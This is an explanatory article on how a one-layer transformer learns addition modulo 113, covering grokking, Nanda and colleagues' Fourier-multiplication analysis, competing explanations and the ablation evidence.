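# How a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113: the 2022 grokking analysis, its ICLR paper and the studies that followed

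## Grokking and modular addition before August 2022

In August 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, two independent researchers, posted an analysis of a small neural network that had learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Usually nobody knows what method the finished formula uses. Nanda and Lieberum worked out the method from the weights. The network turns each number into sine and cosine waves and combines them with trigonometric identities, though nobody had built this method into it. With three more authors, they expanded the post into a conference paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023).

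The result drew attention partly because such complete accounts of how a trained network works were rare, and partly because the network had shown grokking, a behaviour that researchers at OpenAI had reported in January of the same year. A network that groks fits its training examples early, performs poorly on unseen ones for a long time, and then abruptly becomes good at them. Several explanations for this were circulating by the summer. Anyone who knew the final algorithm could look for parts of it in earlier snapshots of the weights, and so check what was happening before the abrupt improvement.

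### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 150 wraps round to 37. In general, the numbers run from 0 to P − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by P, written (a + b) mod P.

For P = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained their main network, the mainline model, on 30% of them (about 3,830) and held back the rest as test data. A network that had only memorized the training answers would fail on the test questions.

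Accuracy and loss measure how well a network is doing during training. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the network's top-scoring answer is correct. Loss also depends on the network's confidence. The loss on one question is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, and the reported loss is the average over questions. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, about 4.7, and one that puts 99% on the correct answer has a loss of about 0.01. Confident mistakes can push the loss far above 4.7.

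Training proceeds in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the training loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. Weight decay adds a second pull, toward zero:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ is the set of all the weights, L is the loss, η is the step size and λ is the rate of shrinkage. The mainline model's optimizer, AdamW, processes the gradient more elaborately but shrinks the weights in the same way, by 0.1% per step. If gradient updates don't counteract this shrinkage, a weight falls to about 37% of its original size in a thousand steps. Weight decay therefore favours the solution that needs smaller weights when two solutions fit the training data equally well.

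### Inside a one-layer transformer

The mainline model is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with a single layer. It takes three symbols, or tokens, in sequence: a, b and an equals sign. It outputs the answer at the position of the equals sign.

Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all zero except for a single 1. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix W_E selects one column, so each number has its own list of 128 weights, which are random at first. The input contains no information that 5 and 6 are consecutive. The network also adds a learned vector for each of the three positions.

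Attention comes next and is the only stage that moves information between positions. At the equals sign, each of four parallel attention heads computes a score for every position, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses these shares to take a weighted sum of linearly transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic action of a head as moving information, and treats the choice of source (the shares) separately from the content that gets copied. The heads add their outputs to the 128 numbers already at the equals sign, so that position now contains information from both a and b.

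The 512 hidden neurons then act on those 128 numbers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum z and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so positive sums pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. A purely linear network cannot multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, because weighted sums of weighted sums are still weighted sums. The ReLU makes such multiplication possible, at least approximately. So does attention, which multiplies vectors computed from the tokens by shares that are also computed from the tokens.

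Finally, an output matrix W_out maps the neuron activations back to 128 numbers, and an unembedding matrix W_U turns those into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Multiplying W_U by W_out gives a matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns, called the neuron-logit map W_L. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks make no significant use of the connection that bypasses the neurons, so W_L times the neuron activations gives nearly all of the logits.

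### Functions as sums of waves

A function on the numbers 0 to P − 1 is just a list of P values, and any such list is a sum of waves. For odd P the waves are the constant 1 and, for each frequency k from 1 to (P − 1)/2, the pair cos(2πkn/P) and sin(2πkn/P). That makes P waves for P values. Higher frequencies add nothing, because at whole numbers the cosine of frequency P − k coincides with the cosine of frequency k and the sine only changes sign. This set of waves is the Fourier basis. For P = 113 it has 56 frequencies. For P = 5 it has two, and the whole basis fits in a small table:

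| Wave | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cos(2πn/5) | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| sin(2πn/5) | 0 | 0.951 | 0.588 | −0.588 | −0.951 |
| cos(4πn/5) | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| sin(4πn/5) | 0 | 0.588 | −0.951 | 0.951 | −0.588 |

The entry-by-entry products of any two different rows add up to zero. We can therefore find how much of a given wave a function contains by multiplying the function's values by that wave's row, adding the products, and dividing by 5 for the constant row or 5/2 for the others. For example, the values 5, 3.618, 1.382, 1.382, 3.618 total 15, so the constant has coefficient 3. Multiplying them by the first cosine row gives 5 + 1.118 − 1.118 − 1.118 + 1.118 = 5, so that wave has coefficient 2. The second cosine row gives 5 − 2.927 + 0.427 + 0.427 − 2.927 = 0, and both sine rows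 also give zero. The function is therefore 3 + 2cos(2πn/5), which describes all five values with two terms. The discrete Fourier transform does this calculation for every wave in the basis.

By contrast, the spike 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 has only one non-zero value, but writing it as a sum takes the constant and every cosine in the table: 1/5 + (2/5)cos(2πn/5) + (2/5)cos(4πn/5).

A function that rises and falls smoothly k times around the clock matches the waves of frequency k and cancels against the rest, so nearly all its Fourier coefficients are zero. If the repeating shape is less smooth, multiples of k also appear, but only a few unless the shape has sharp corners. A random list of 113 values would spread over all 113 waves. If the Fourier transform of some part of a network has only a handful of large terms, there is good reason to suspect that the part works with waves. The same holds for quantities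 that depend on both a and b. Their basis consists of products of a wave in a and a wave in b, and there are 12,769 such products for P = 113.

### The discovery at OpenAI

Grokking was discovered partly by accident. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a language model had to see before it could add any two numbers, and they left some runs going for days instead of the hours they had intended. Normal practice would have hidden the effect. Researchers typically stop training once the test loss begins to rise, according to Quanta Magazine (2024), because the network has begun to overfit, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. The name comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to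 understand it completely.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 non-embedding weights to complete tables of the form x ∘ y = z. The operations included addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials modulo 97, and the composition of permutations of five objects. Every element was a bare symbol, so the network had to fill in the missing entries from the part of the table it was given, as in a Sudoku.

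Their best-known run used division modulo 97 with half of the table for training. Training accuracy reached nearly 100% in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy (they call it validation accuracy) barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

The delay was shorter with larger training sets. For permutations, when the network had around 25 to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. On some tables, the networks memorized the training entries but never generalized within the allotted steps. This happened with x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even when they had 95% of the entries.

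Power and colleagues also compared training methods on the permutation task. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. Their million-step run used no weight decay, because they wanted to show how late generalization can begin. Its result is hard to explain if grokking depends on weight decay alone. Nanda and colleagues later saw no grokking in their own networks without regularization, the general term for methods, such as weight decay, that favour simpler solutions. They also cite a proposal by Thilak and co-workers that an optimizer instability called the "slingshot mechanism" can replace an explicit penalty.

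A figure in the OpenAI paper contained an early sign of the later result. Power and colleagues took the output-layer weights for each possible answer and projected them onto a plane. For modular addition, a line joining each number to the number 8 higher formed a ring, and such structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. They did not explain how a ring might help a network add.

### A random walk or a better representation

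Within days, Beren Millidge offered an early explanation in *Grokking Grokking* (2022), a blog post he labelled as mostly speculative intuition. He suggested that the network finds the general solution through random drift in its weights. A network with many more weights than it needs can fit its training data in infinitely many ways, and Millidge pictured these settings of the weights as one connected surface. In his account, training first brings the network to a more or less random point on the surface, where it has almost certainly only memorized the data. The loss and its gradient are then zero, but ordinary training estimates each step from a random batch of examples, and the noise in those estimates keeps moving the weights along the surface. Given long enough, they reach one of the rare regions where the network also gives correct answers on unseen data. Weight decay speeds this up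 if the good regions lie near zero, because it shrinks the area left to search.

On this account, nothing inside the network needs to improve before the jump, so anyone who can recognise a partly built solution can test the hypothesis. Power and colleagues had already seen some generalization when every step used the full training set, which counts against the hypothesis because there is then no sampling noise to drive a walk. It is also unclear why a walk that reaches a good region should stay there. Millidge addressed this question in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023). He observed that networks rarely "un-grok" and argued that the noise pushes them toward flatter parts of the loss surface, which should generalize better. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, and *The Geometry of Grokking*, by Musat (2025), later replaced the walk with a directed drift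 toward smaller weights.

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues at MIT built a toy network that adds the embeddings of its two inputs as vectors and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Suppose the task is ordinary addition and the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉, where E denotes an embedding, the decoder receives the same input for both problems, so a decoder that has learned to output 14 for the first must also output 14 for the second. Four embeddings related in this way form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues measured the share of possible parallelograms that a network had formed and found that the accuracy predicted from this geometry matched the measured accuracy.

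The theory also explains why the model needs a minimum amount of training data. Training examples with equal sums pull the embeddings into parallelograms, and with enough of these examples, the only arrangement left is the numbers evenly spaced along a line. For the numbers 0 to 9, the predicted threshold was about 40% of the addition table, which matched the experimental results.

Liu and colleagues then varied the learning rates and the weight decay and sorted the outcomes into four phases. In comprehension, training and test accuracy both pass 90%, less than 1,000 steps apart. In grokking, both pass 90% but with a longer gap. In memorization, only training accuracy passes 90%, and in confusion neither does. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorization, which suggested to them that badly chosen training settings cause it.

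They also trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and plotted its embeddings along their two main directions of variation. The plot showed no order while the network was memorizing, but the numbers lay on a circle when test accuracy became perfect. The circle is a strong but incomplete clue to how the transformer adds. The toy network had vector addition built in, whereas a transformer has to learn how to combine two inputs, and a plot of embeddings doesn't show what the attention heads and neurons do with them.

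### Circuits and hidden progress

The tools for answering that came from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights what it computes. Elhage and colleagues, a group at Anthropic that included Nanda, compared it to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. The field's central term, "circuit", comes from earlier research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that networks compute with features, meaning directions in the space of a layer's neuron activations that correspond to something recognisable. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them, such as one that recognises a car by combining features for wheels and windows. They also proposed that similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks, which they called universality. They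 labelled all these claims speculative.

By the end of 2021, this work covered only very small transformers. Elhage and colleagues reverse engineered toy models with at most two layers and no hidden neurons, and they called their lack of progress on neuron layers a major weakness. The modular addition network does much of its computation in such a layer.

In July 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of k of them, at positions the network has to discover. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess with two correct positions correlates with the answer no better than a guess with none. Networks still learned the task. The error typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, as if the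 network had been guessing at random until it found the right positions.

Barak and colleagues traced the learning to the gradient rather than blind search, and proved for some network types that this mechanism is sufficient. At the start of training, the gradient differs slightly in size between the k relevant positions and the rest, so each step strengthens the relevant weights a little, long before the error changes. The training times were evidence against blind search, which is most likely to succeed on its first try, because none of a million runs finished unusually early. The time to success also depended heavily on the starting weights and little on which random examples a run drew. With a limited training set and weight decay, the same task produced grokking.

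Barak and colleagues defined hidden progress measures as numbers computed from the current state of training that predict when the network will succeed. One of theirs is the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value. They could choose this measure because they knew from theory which weights should grow. Modular addition had no such theory, so someone first had to find out what the trained network computes.

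## How the network adds two numbers

The main model reads the sequence "a b =", with P = 113. It uses a vector of 128 numbers for each position and has 512 ReLU neurons and four attention heads, each working with vectors of 32 numbers. Nanda and colleagues left out LayerNorm, a step in most transformers that rescales each vector to a standard size. They also trained separate embedding and unembedding matrices, whereas some models use one matrix for both. The matrices contain about 227,000 weights in total.

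The network has no LayerNorm, so only three operations between the input and the logits are nonlinear: the softmax that produces the attention shares, the multiplication of those shares by the copied vectors, and the ReLU. Any product of a wave in a and a wave in b must come from one of these.

### The algorithm on paper

Nanda and colleagues call the learned method Fourier multiplication, while *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls it the Clock algorithm. The network runs it in parallel for a few frequencies k. At frequency k, the angle representing a number increases by w_k = 2πk/113 each time the number increases by 1.

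At each frequency, the network begins by replacing each of the two inputs with a pair of numbers, the cosine and the sine of its angle. It then multiplies these in pairs and combines the products, using the school formulas for the sum of two angles. Let x stand for the angle w_k a and y for the angle w_k b, so that x + y is w_k(a+b), the angle for the sum:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

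$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

(The paper's version of the first formula has a misprint: cos(w_k a) appears twice, and the second should be cos(w_k b).) The same kind of formula then compares the sum with every possible answer c from 0 to 112:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

Finally, the network adds up these cosines over its frequencies, each with some positive weight α_k, to get the logit for c:

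$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here that means k(a + b − c) is a multiple of 113. Because 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, a + b − c must be a multiple of 113, so c is the correct answer. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns to its angle, so 150 and 37 have the same angle at every frequency, and the procedure needs no separate step to take the remainder.

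*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the same steps as rotations. A pointer turns by the angle for a, then further by the angle for b. Then, for each candidate c, it turns back by the angle for c. The correct answer is the c that returns the pointer to where it started.

### A worked example

Take a = 100 and b = 50, whose sum modulo 113 is 37, and start with frequency 14. Each step along the number line is now 14/113 of a turn, about 44.6°. The number 100 therefore lies at 1,400/113 turns, which is 12 full turns and 44/113 of another, or 140.2°. The number 50 lies at 6 full turns and 22/113, or 70.1°. The four waves are:

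- cos(w₁₄ · 100) = −0.768 and sin(w₁₄ · 100) = 0.640
- cos(w₁₄ · 50) = 0.341 and sin(w₁₄ · 50) = 0.940

The angle-sum formulas give (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864 for the cosine of the sum and (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504 for the sine. These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, the sum of the two angles. The number 37 also lies at 210.3°, after 4 full turns and 66/113 of another. Its score is (−0.864)² + (−0.504)² = 1, the maximum.

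The wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, almost as high as 37, because it lies right next to 37 on the circle, at 5 full turns and 65/113. The same problem occurs at any single frequency. The 113 numbers always occupy the same 113 evenly spaced points, only in a different order, so the correct answer always has two neighbours that score 0.998. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a difference of 0.0015 gives the correct answer and its neighbours almost equal probabilities. To give the correct answer a probability of 99%, the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 3,400, which would take large weights that weight decay penalises.

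But the order of the numbers does change with the frequency, so each frequency has different near misses. The numbers 37 and 45 are 8 apart, and at frequency 35 eight steps come to 2 full turns and 54/113, almost half a turn. There 45 scores −0.990. The table gives the scores of the correct answer and two wrong ones at all five key frequencies:

| Frequency k | Answer 37 | Answer 45 | Answer 53 |
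|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Adding the five cosines with equal weights gives 45 a total of about 1.4, against 5 for the correct answer, 37. The hardest wrong answers to exclude are 21 and 53, which are each 16 away from 37. Frequencies 14 and 35 alone would give 53 a total of 1.96 out of 2, so frequencies 41 and 52 are needed to separate it from 37. (The paper's appendix gives the cosine at frequency 52 as −0.56, but the value is −0.65.) The gap between the correct answer and its closest rivals is 2.41 with all five frequencies, compared with 0.0015 with only one. Multiplying each cosine by less than 3 is then enough to give the correct answer a probability of 99%.

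Nanda and colleagues call this constructive interference. All the waves peak together at the correct answer, and at every other answer at least some of them partly cancel each other. The trained network weights its five waves unequally, so its logits differ from the sums in the table.

### The embedding as a lookup table

The embedding doesn't have to calculate cosines, because each of its 128 coordinates stores a value for each of the 113 numbers. If one coordinate holds cos(w_k · 0) for the number 0, cos(w_k · 1) for the number 1, and so on, selecting the column for n returns cos(w_k n) in that coordinate. The embedding could store any other function of the input just as easily, as *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) points out, so the waves come from training rather than the architecture.

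In the trained network, each wave has its own direction in the 128-dimensional space rather than its own coordinate, and a later part of the network can recover its value with a weighted sum of the coordinates. Every frequency needs two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. The mainline embedding contains six frequencies (14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so it uses twelve directions. Weight decay has shrunk the other waves to almost nothing. The neurons don't use frequency 31, and Nanda and Lieberum report that they don't know why.

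### Attention as multiplication

At the equals sign, each head divides its attention among the three positions. On average, only 0.1% to 0.4% goes to the equals sign itself, so the shares for the two input numbers add up to almost 1. Softmax over two scores is the same as a sigmoid of their difference. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

The scores turn out to be simple too. A score depends on the vector at the equals sign, which is the same for every question, and on the number at the position being scored. It is therefore another lookup table, with one entry C_j[n] for each number n, and head j uses the same table for both positions:

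$$\text{share of } a = \sigma\big(C_j[a] - C_j[b]\big)$$

In each of the four heads, this table is close to a wave with a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues also found that a straight line is a good substitute for the sigmoid over the range of scores the network produces. Together, the two approximations give

$$\text{share of } a \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + s(a) - s(b), \qquad s(n) = \alpha\cos(w_k n) + \beta\sin(w_k n)$$

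with these values for the four heads:

| Head | Frequency k | α | β | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 | multiplies waves |
| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 | amplifies the embedding |
| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 | multiplies waves |
| 3 | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 | amplifies the embedding |

To see where the multiplication happens, let V[n] be the vector that a head copies from a position holding the number n. The head's output is the share of a times V[a] plus the share of b times V[b]. With the formula above, this becomes

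$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V[a]+V[b]\big) + \big(s(a)-s(b)\big)\big(V[a]-V[b]\big)$$

The second term multiplies a wave in one input by whatever the head copies from the other. For simplicity, suppose that s(n) = α cos(w_k n) and that one component of V[n] is sin(w_k n). The products that mix a and b are then −α[cos(w_k a) sin(w_k b) + sin(w_k a) cos(w_k b)], which equals −α sin(w_k(a+b)). The head thus produces the sine of the sum, plus terms that depend on a alone or b alone. Heads 0 and 2 work this way, and the vectors they copy consist almost entirely of waves at the frequency that also controls their attention.

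One such head cannot compute the cosine of the sum by itself, because the formula needs both cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k a) sin(w_k b). If another component of V[n] is cos(w_k n), the head also supplies the first product, but it cannot produce the second because its attention shares contain only the cosine.

Heads 1 and 3 instead copy nearly identical vectors, which contain all five key frequencies. α and β have almost the same size in both heads but opposite signs, so head 3 gives b approximately the same share of attention that head 1 gives a. The multiplication therefore cancels when their outputs are added, leaving V[a] + V[b]. This adds stronger copies of the embedded waves at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay pushes the embedding matrix to be small, and that the network compensates by using these two heads to amplify the waves.

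This division of labour leaves frequencies 14, 41 and 42 without any head that multiplies them. Their products have to come from the neurons.

### How a ReLU makes products

Nanda and Lieberum regard attention as the obvious place for a transformer to multiply, and Nanda was surprised to find the ReLUs doing it as well. With x = w_k a and y = w_k b as before, consider a neuron that receives 0.5 + cos x + cos y. Nanda and Lieberum give the approximation

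$$\text{ReLU}(0.5 + \cos x + \cos y) \approx 0.71 + 0.695\cos x + 0.695\cos y + 0.43\cos x\cos y$$

The neuron only adds its inputs and cuts off negative values, yet its output contains a product of the two cosines. The effect of one cosine on the output depends on the other, as it does in a product. When both cosines are 1, the neuron receives and outputs 2.5. When one is 1 and the other is −1, it receives and outputs 0.5. When both are −1, it receives −1.5 and outputs 0. Raising cos y from −1 to 1 therefore increases the output by 2 if cos x is 1, but by only 0.5 if cos x is −1.

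A neuron that squared its input would multiply the cosines more directly, since (cos x + cos y)² contains the term 2 cos x cos y. *An Interactive Introduction to Grokking and Mechanistic Interpretability* says that in a network without attention, the ReLU is close enough to the squaring used in an exact solution.

The approximation also contains a constant and two single waves, which the algorithm doesn't need, and it has no sin x sin y. Combining several neurons takes care of both. Let N_φ be a neuron that receives the same waves shifted by an angle φ:

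$$N_\varphi = \text{ReLU}\big(0.5 + \cos(x+\varphi) + \cos(y+\varphi)\big)$$

A shift of 90° turns the cosines into negative sines, so the product in N₉₀ is sin x sin y. A shift of 180° reverses the sign of the single waves but leaves the product alone, because two minus signs cancel. Adding N₀ and N₁₈₀ and subtracting N₉₀ and N₂₇₀ removes the constants and the single waves and leaves

$$N_0 - N_{90} + N_{180} - N_{270} \approx 0.86\,(\cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y) = 0.86\cos(x+y)$$

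Four more neurons, with shifts of 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, produce the sine of the sum in the same way. This is the smallest arrangement that shows the principle. The trained network has dozens of neurons for each key frequency. Later authors have described such a group as performing numerical integration.

The four-neuron version also fails when a and b lie almost half a turn apart, because their waves cancel before they reach the neurons. All four neurons then output about 0.5, and the combination gives roughly 0 whatever the sum is. Two numbers that are almost half a turn apart at one frequency usually are not at another, so adding up several frequencies helps here too. The same failure is the main weakness of the Pizza algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues found in networks with fixed attention.

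The neurons of the mainline model are less tidy than N₀ or N₉₀ but follow the same pattern. Neuron 0 works at frequency 42. According to Nanda and Lieberum, its product terms have the proportions

$$36(\cos x\sin y + \sin x\cos y) - 10\cos x\cos y + 38\sin x\sin y$$

The angle formulas turn this into 36 sin(x+y) − 24 cos(x+y) + 14 cos(x−y). Most of it already depends on the sum of the two inputs. A smaller part depends on their difference, and other neurons have to cancel that part. Nanda and Lieberum also found a group of neurons that belong to no particular frequency. These neurons always receive positive input, so the ReLU passes it through unchanged. Nanda and Lieberum could not say how the network uses them.

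### From neurons to an answer

The network must still combine the products into the cosine and sine of the sum, then compare the result with every possible c. Both steps are weighted sums, so a single matrix, the neuron-logit map W_L, can perform them together.

With one row for each answer, W_L could have a rank as high as 113. The rank is the number of independent quantities that pass through a matrix. Nanda and colleagues found that W_L has a rank of approximately 10, two for each key frequency:

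$$W_L \approx \sum_{k} \cos(w_k)\,u_k^T + \sin(w_k)\,v_k^T$$

In this formula, cos(w_k) stands for the list of the 113 values cos(w_k c), one for each answer c, and sin(w_k) for the corresponding list of sines. The vectors u_k and v_k each contain 512 weights, one per neuron. The u_k-weighted sum of the neuron activations is a multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)), and the v_k-weighted sum is about the same multiple of sin(w_k(a+b)). In the worked example at frequency 14, these two sums are proportional to −0.864 and −0.504. For each answer c, W_L multiplies the two sums by cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) respectively, then adds the results over the five frequencies to get the logit.

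W_L thus reduces the 512 activations to ten numbers, which almost completely determine the 113 logits. Many neurons contain terms such as cos(w_k a), which depend on only one input and would favour certain answers regardless of the other. Nanda and Lieberum found that these terms cancel out when W_L adds up the neurons.

The cosine of the sum exists only as a particular weighted combination of many neurons, so someone inspecting them one at a time could easily miss it.

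### Why earlier plots showed circles

The algorithm explains the rings that other researchers had seen in plots of embeddings before anyone knew how these networks add. An embedding that stores cos(w_k n) and sin(w_k n) places each number n on a circle, at the angle w_k n. Liu and colleagues had plotted their transformer's embeddings along the two directions of greatest variation. When a trained embedding contains little except a few pairs of waves, those two directions are likely to be the cosine and sine of its strongest frequency, and the plot shows a ring.

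A plot of the first two directions of variation in the embeddings shows only one frequency. Zhong and colleagues examined more directions in networks trained on addition modulo 59. The first six contained three separate circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Their standard transformer still answered every question correctly when it used only those six directions of its embeddings.

The algorithm also explains why lines joining each number to the number 8 higher traced out the ring in the plot by Power and colleagues. The mainline model has the same order at frequency 14, where adding 8 moves a number 112/113 of a turn around the circle, so the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105. If the OpenAI network added modulo 97, like the others in that study, a wave of frequency 12 would produce the ring, because 12 × 8 = 96 and adding 8 would therefore move a number 96/97 of a turn.

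Power and colleagues also noticed that their networks grouped numbers by their remainders, and they coloured the plot by the remainder after division by 8. The order of the ring makes such groups unavoidable. Steps of 8 around the ring go through 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 96, which all leave a remainder of 0. The next step wraps round to 7 and starts an arc of numbers that leave a remainder of 7.

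Their plot used the output layer's weights instead of the input embedding, and the algorithm should produce a ring there too. The network needs cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) to score an answer c, so the output weights place the possible answers on circles, as the embedding does with the inputs.

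## The evidence that the network works this way

A network could add correctly without Fourier multiplication, either by memorizing all 12,769 answers or by combining waves in some other way. Nanda and colleagues therefore examined periodic patterns in the mainline model's activations, the structure of its neuron-logit map, and the behaviour of individual heads and neurons. They also ran ablations, replacing or deleting parts of the network and measuring the loss again.

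Many of their results are fractions of variance explained (FVE). If y is a measured quantity, ȳ its average and ŷ the value that a proposed formula gives, then

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect formula scores 100%, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0%.

### Waves at every stage

Nanda and colleagues looked for waves in the embedding by taking the Fourier transform of each of its 128 coordinates across the 113 numbers, then measuring the combined size of each frequency over all the coordinates. Only six of the 56 frequencies had a noticeable size.

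The attention shares and neuron activations are also periodic, and the logits are simpler still. Only 20 of the 12,769 possible products of a wave in a and a wave in b have a significant size in the logits, namely the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five key frequencies.

It's very unlikely that so few waves would be enough by chance, but periodicity doesn't show how the network combines them. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in networks that use two different algorithms, Clock and Pizza.

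### Ten directions into the logits

Nanda and colleagues approximated the neuron-logit map W_L with its ten cosine and sine directions. The part they left out had a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) below 0.55% of the norm of W_L, or about 0.003% in squared terms.

They then calculated the ten corresponding weighted sums of the neurons for every question and took their Fourier transforms. The table gives the sums with the lowest and the highest FVE:

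| Direction in W_L | Two largest terms in the sum | Approximation | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine, k = 14 | 44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b) | 44.1 cos(w₁₄(a+b)) | 93.2% |
| sine, k = 52 | 64.5 sin(w₅₂a) cos(w₅₂b) + 64.5 cos(w₅₂a) sin(w₅₂b) | 64.5 sin(w₅₂(a+b)) | 98.2% |

In the angle-sum formulas, the two products have coefficients of equal size, with opposite signs for the cosine and the same sign for the sine. All ten sums have the right signs, and the sizes agree to within about 8%. Individual neurons, such as neuron 0, are much less regular.

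The network produces 113³ logits, about 1.4 million, across all questions and possible answers. Nanda and colleagues fitted these logits with the formula Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which has only five adjustable coefficients, and it explained 95% of the variance.

Any network that adds correctly would show part of this success. For example, a lookup table could give the correct answer a logit of 10 and every other answer 0. Its logits would depend only on whether a + b − c is zero, so they would also be a sum of cosines of w_k(a+b−c). But the table's logits would contain all 56 frequencies equally, so any five would explain only 5/56 of the variance, about 9%. The measured 95% therefore rules out a plain lookup table.

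The plain cosine formula's close fit to the logits is much weaker evidence against the Pizza algorithm, which multiplies each cosine by an extra factor, |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|. Even if a network's logits had exactly that form at one frequency, the plain cosine would explain 8/π² of their variance, or about 81%. It can fit the logits of real networks more closely. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a network with constant attention whose neurons mainly carry out the Pizza algorithm. The plain cosine formula fitted its logits with an R² (the same measure as FVE) of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the Pizza formula, because smaller waves at twice each key frequency compensated for the extra factor.

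A good fit to the logits therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. This matters most for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 in the mainline model, where the neurons alone compute the products, as in a network with constant attention. Zhong and colleagues later devised tests that distinguish the two algorithms more directly. In those tests, a standard transformer like the mainline model, but trained with P = 59, behaved like the Clock.

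### Heads and neurons one at a time

Nanda and colleagues also checked the formulas for individual parts. The single-frequency formula for the attention shares explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance, depending on the head. It relies on replacing the sigmoid with a straight line, which explains 97.5% of the variance even though the sigmoid's inputs run from roughly −5 to 5 and the curve flattens well before either end.

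The researchers fitted each neuron's activation with a formula containing the sines and cosines of one key frequency and their products. In 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6%, this formula explains more than 85% of the variance. The outgoing weights, W_L, follow the same division. For example, 44 neurons fit frequency 14, and their columns of W_L contain almost only the sine and cosine of that frequency. The network therefore handles its frequencies in largely separate groups of neurons.

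The good fits are less informative about multiplication, because a ReLU that receives waves of one frequency usually outputs some of their products, whatever the rest of the network does with them. Yip and colleagues also found single-frequency neurons in their constant-attention network.

### Replacing and deleting parts

A formula can fit a component well and still miss something the network needs. Ablations test for this. The table lists the main results for the mainline model:

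| Change to the network | Test loss | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Replace 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | +3% |
| Replace the sigmoid in the attention heads with a straight line | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ | −12% |
| Keep only the ten W_L directions of the neuron activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | −50% |
| Keep only the key-frequency terms of the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | −70% |
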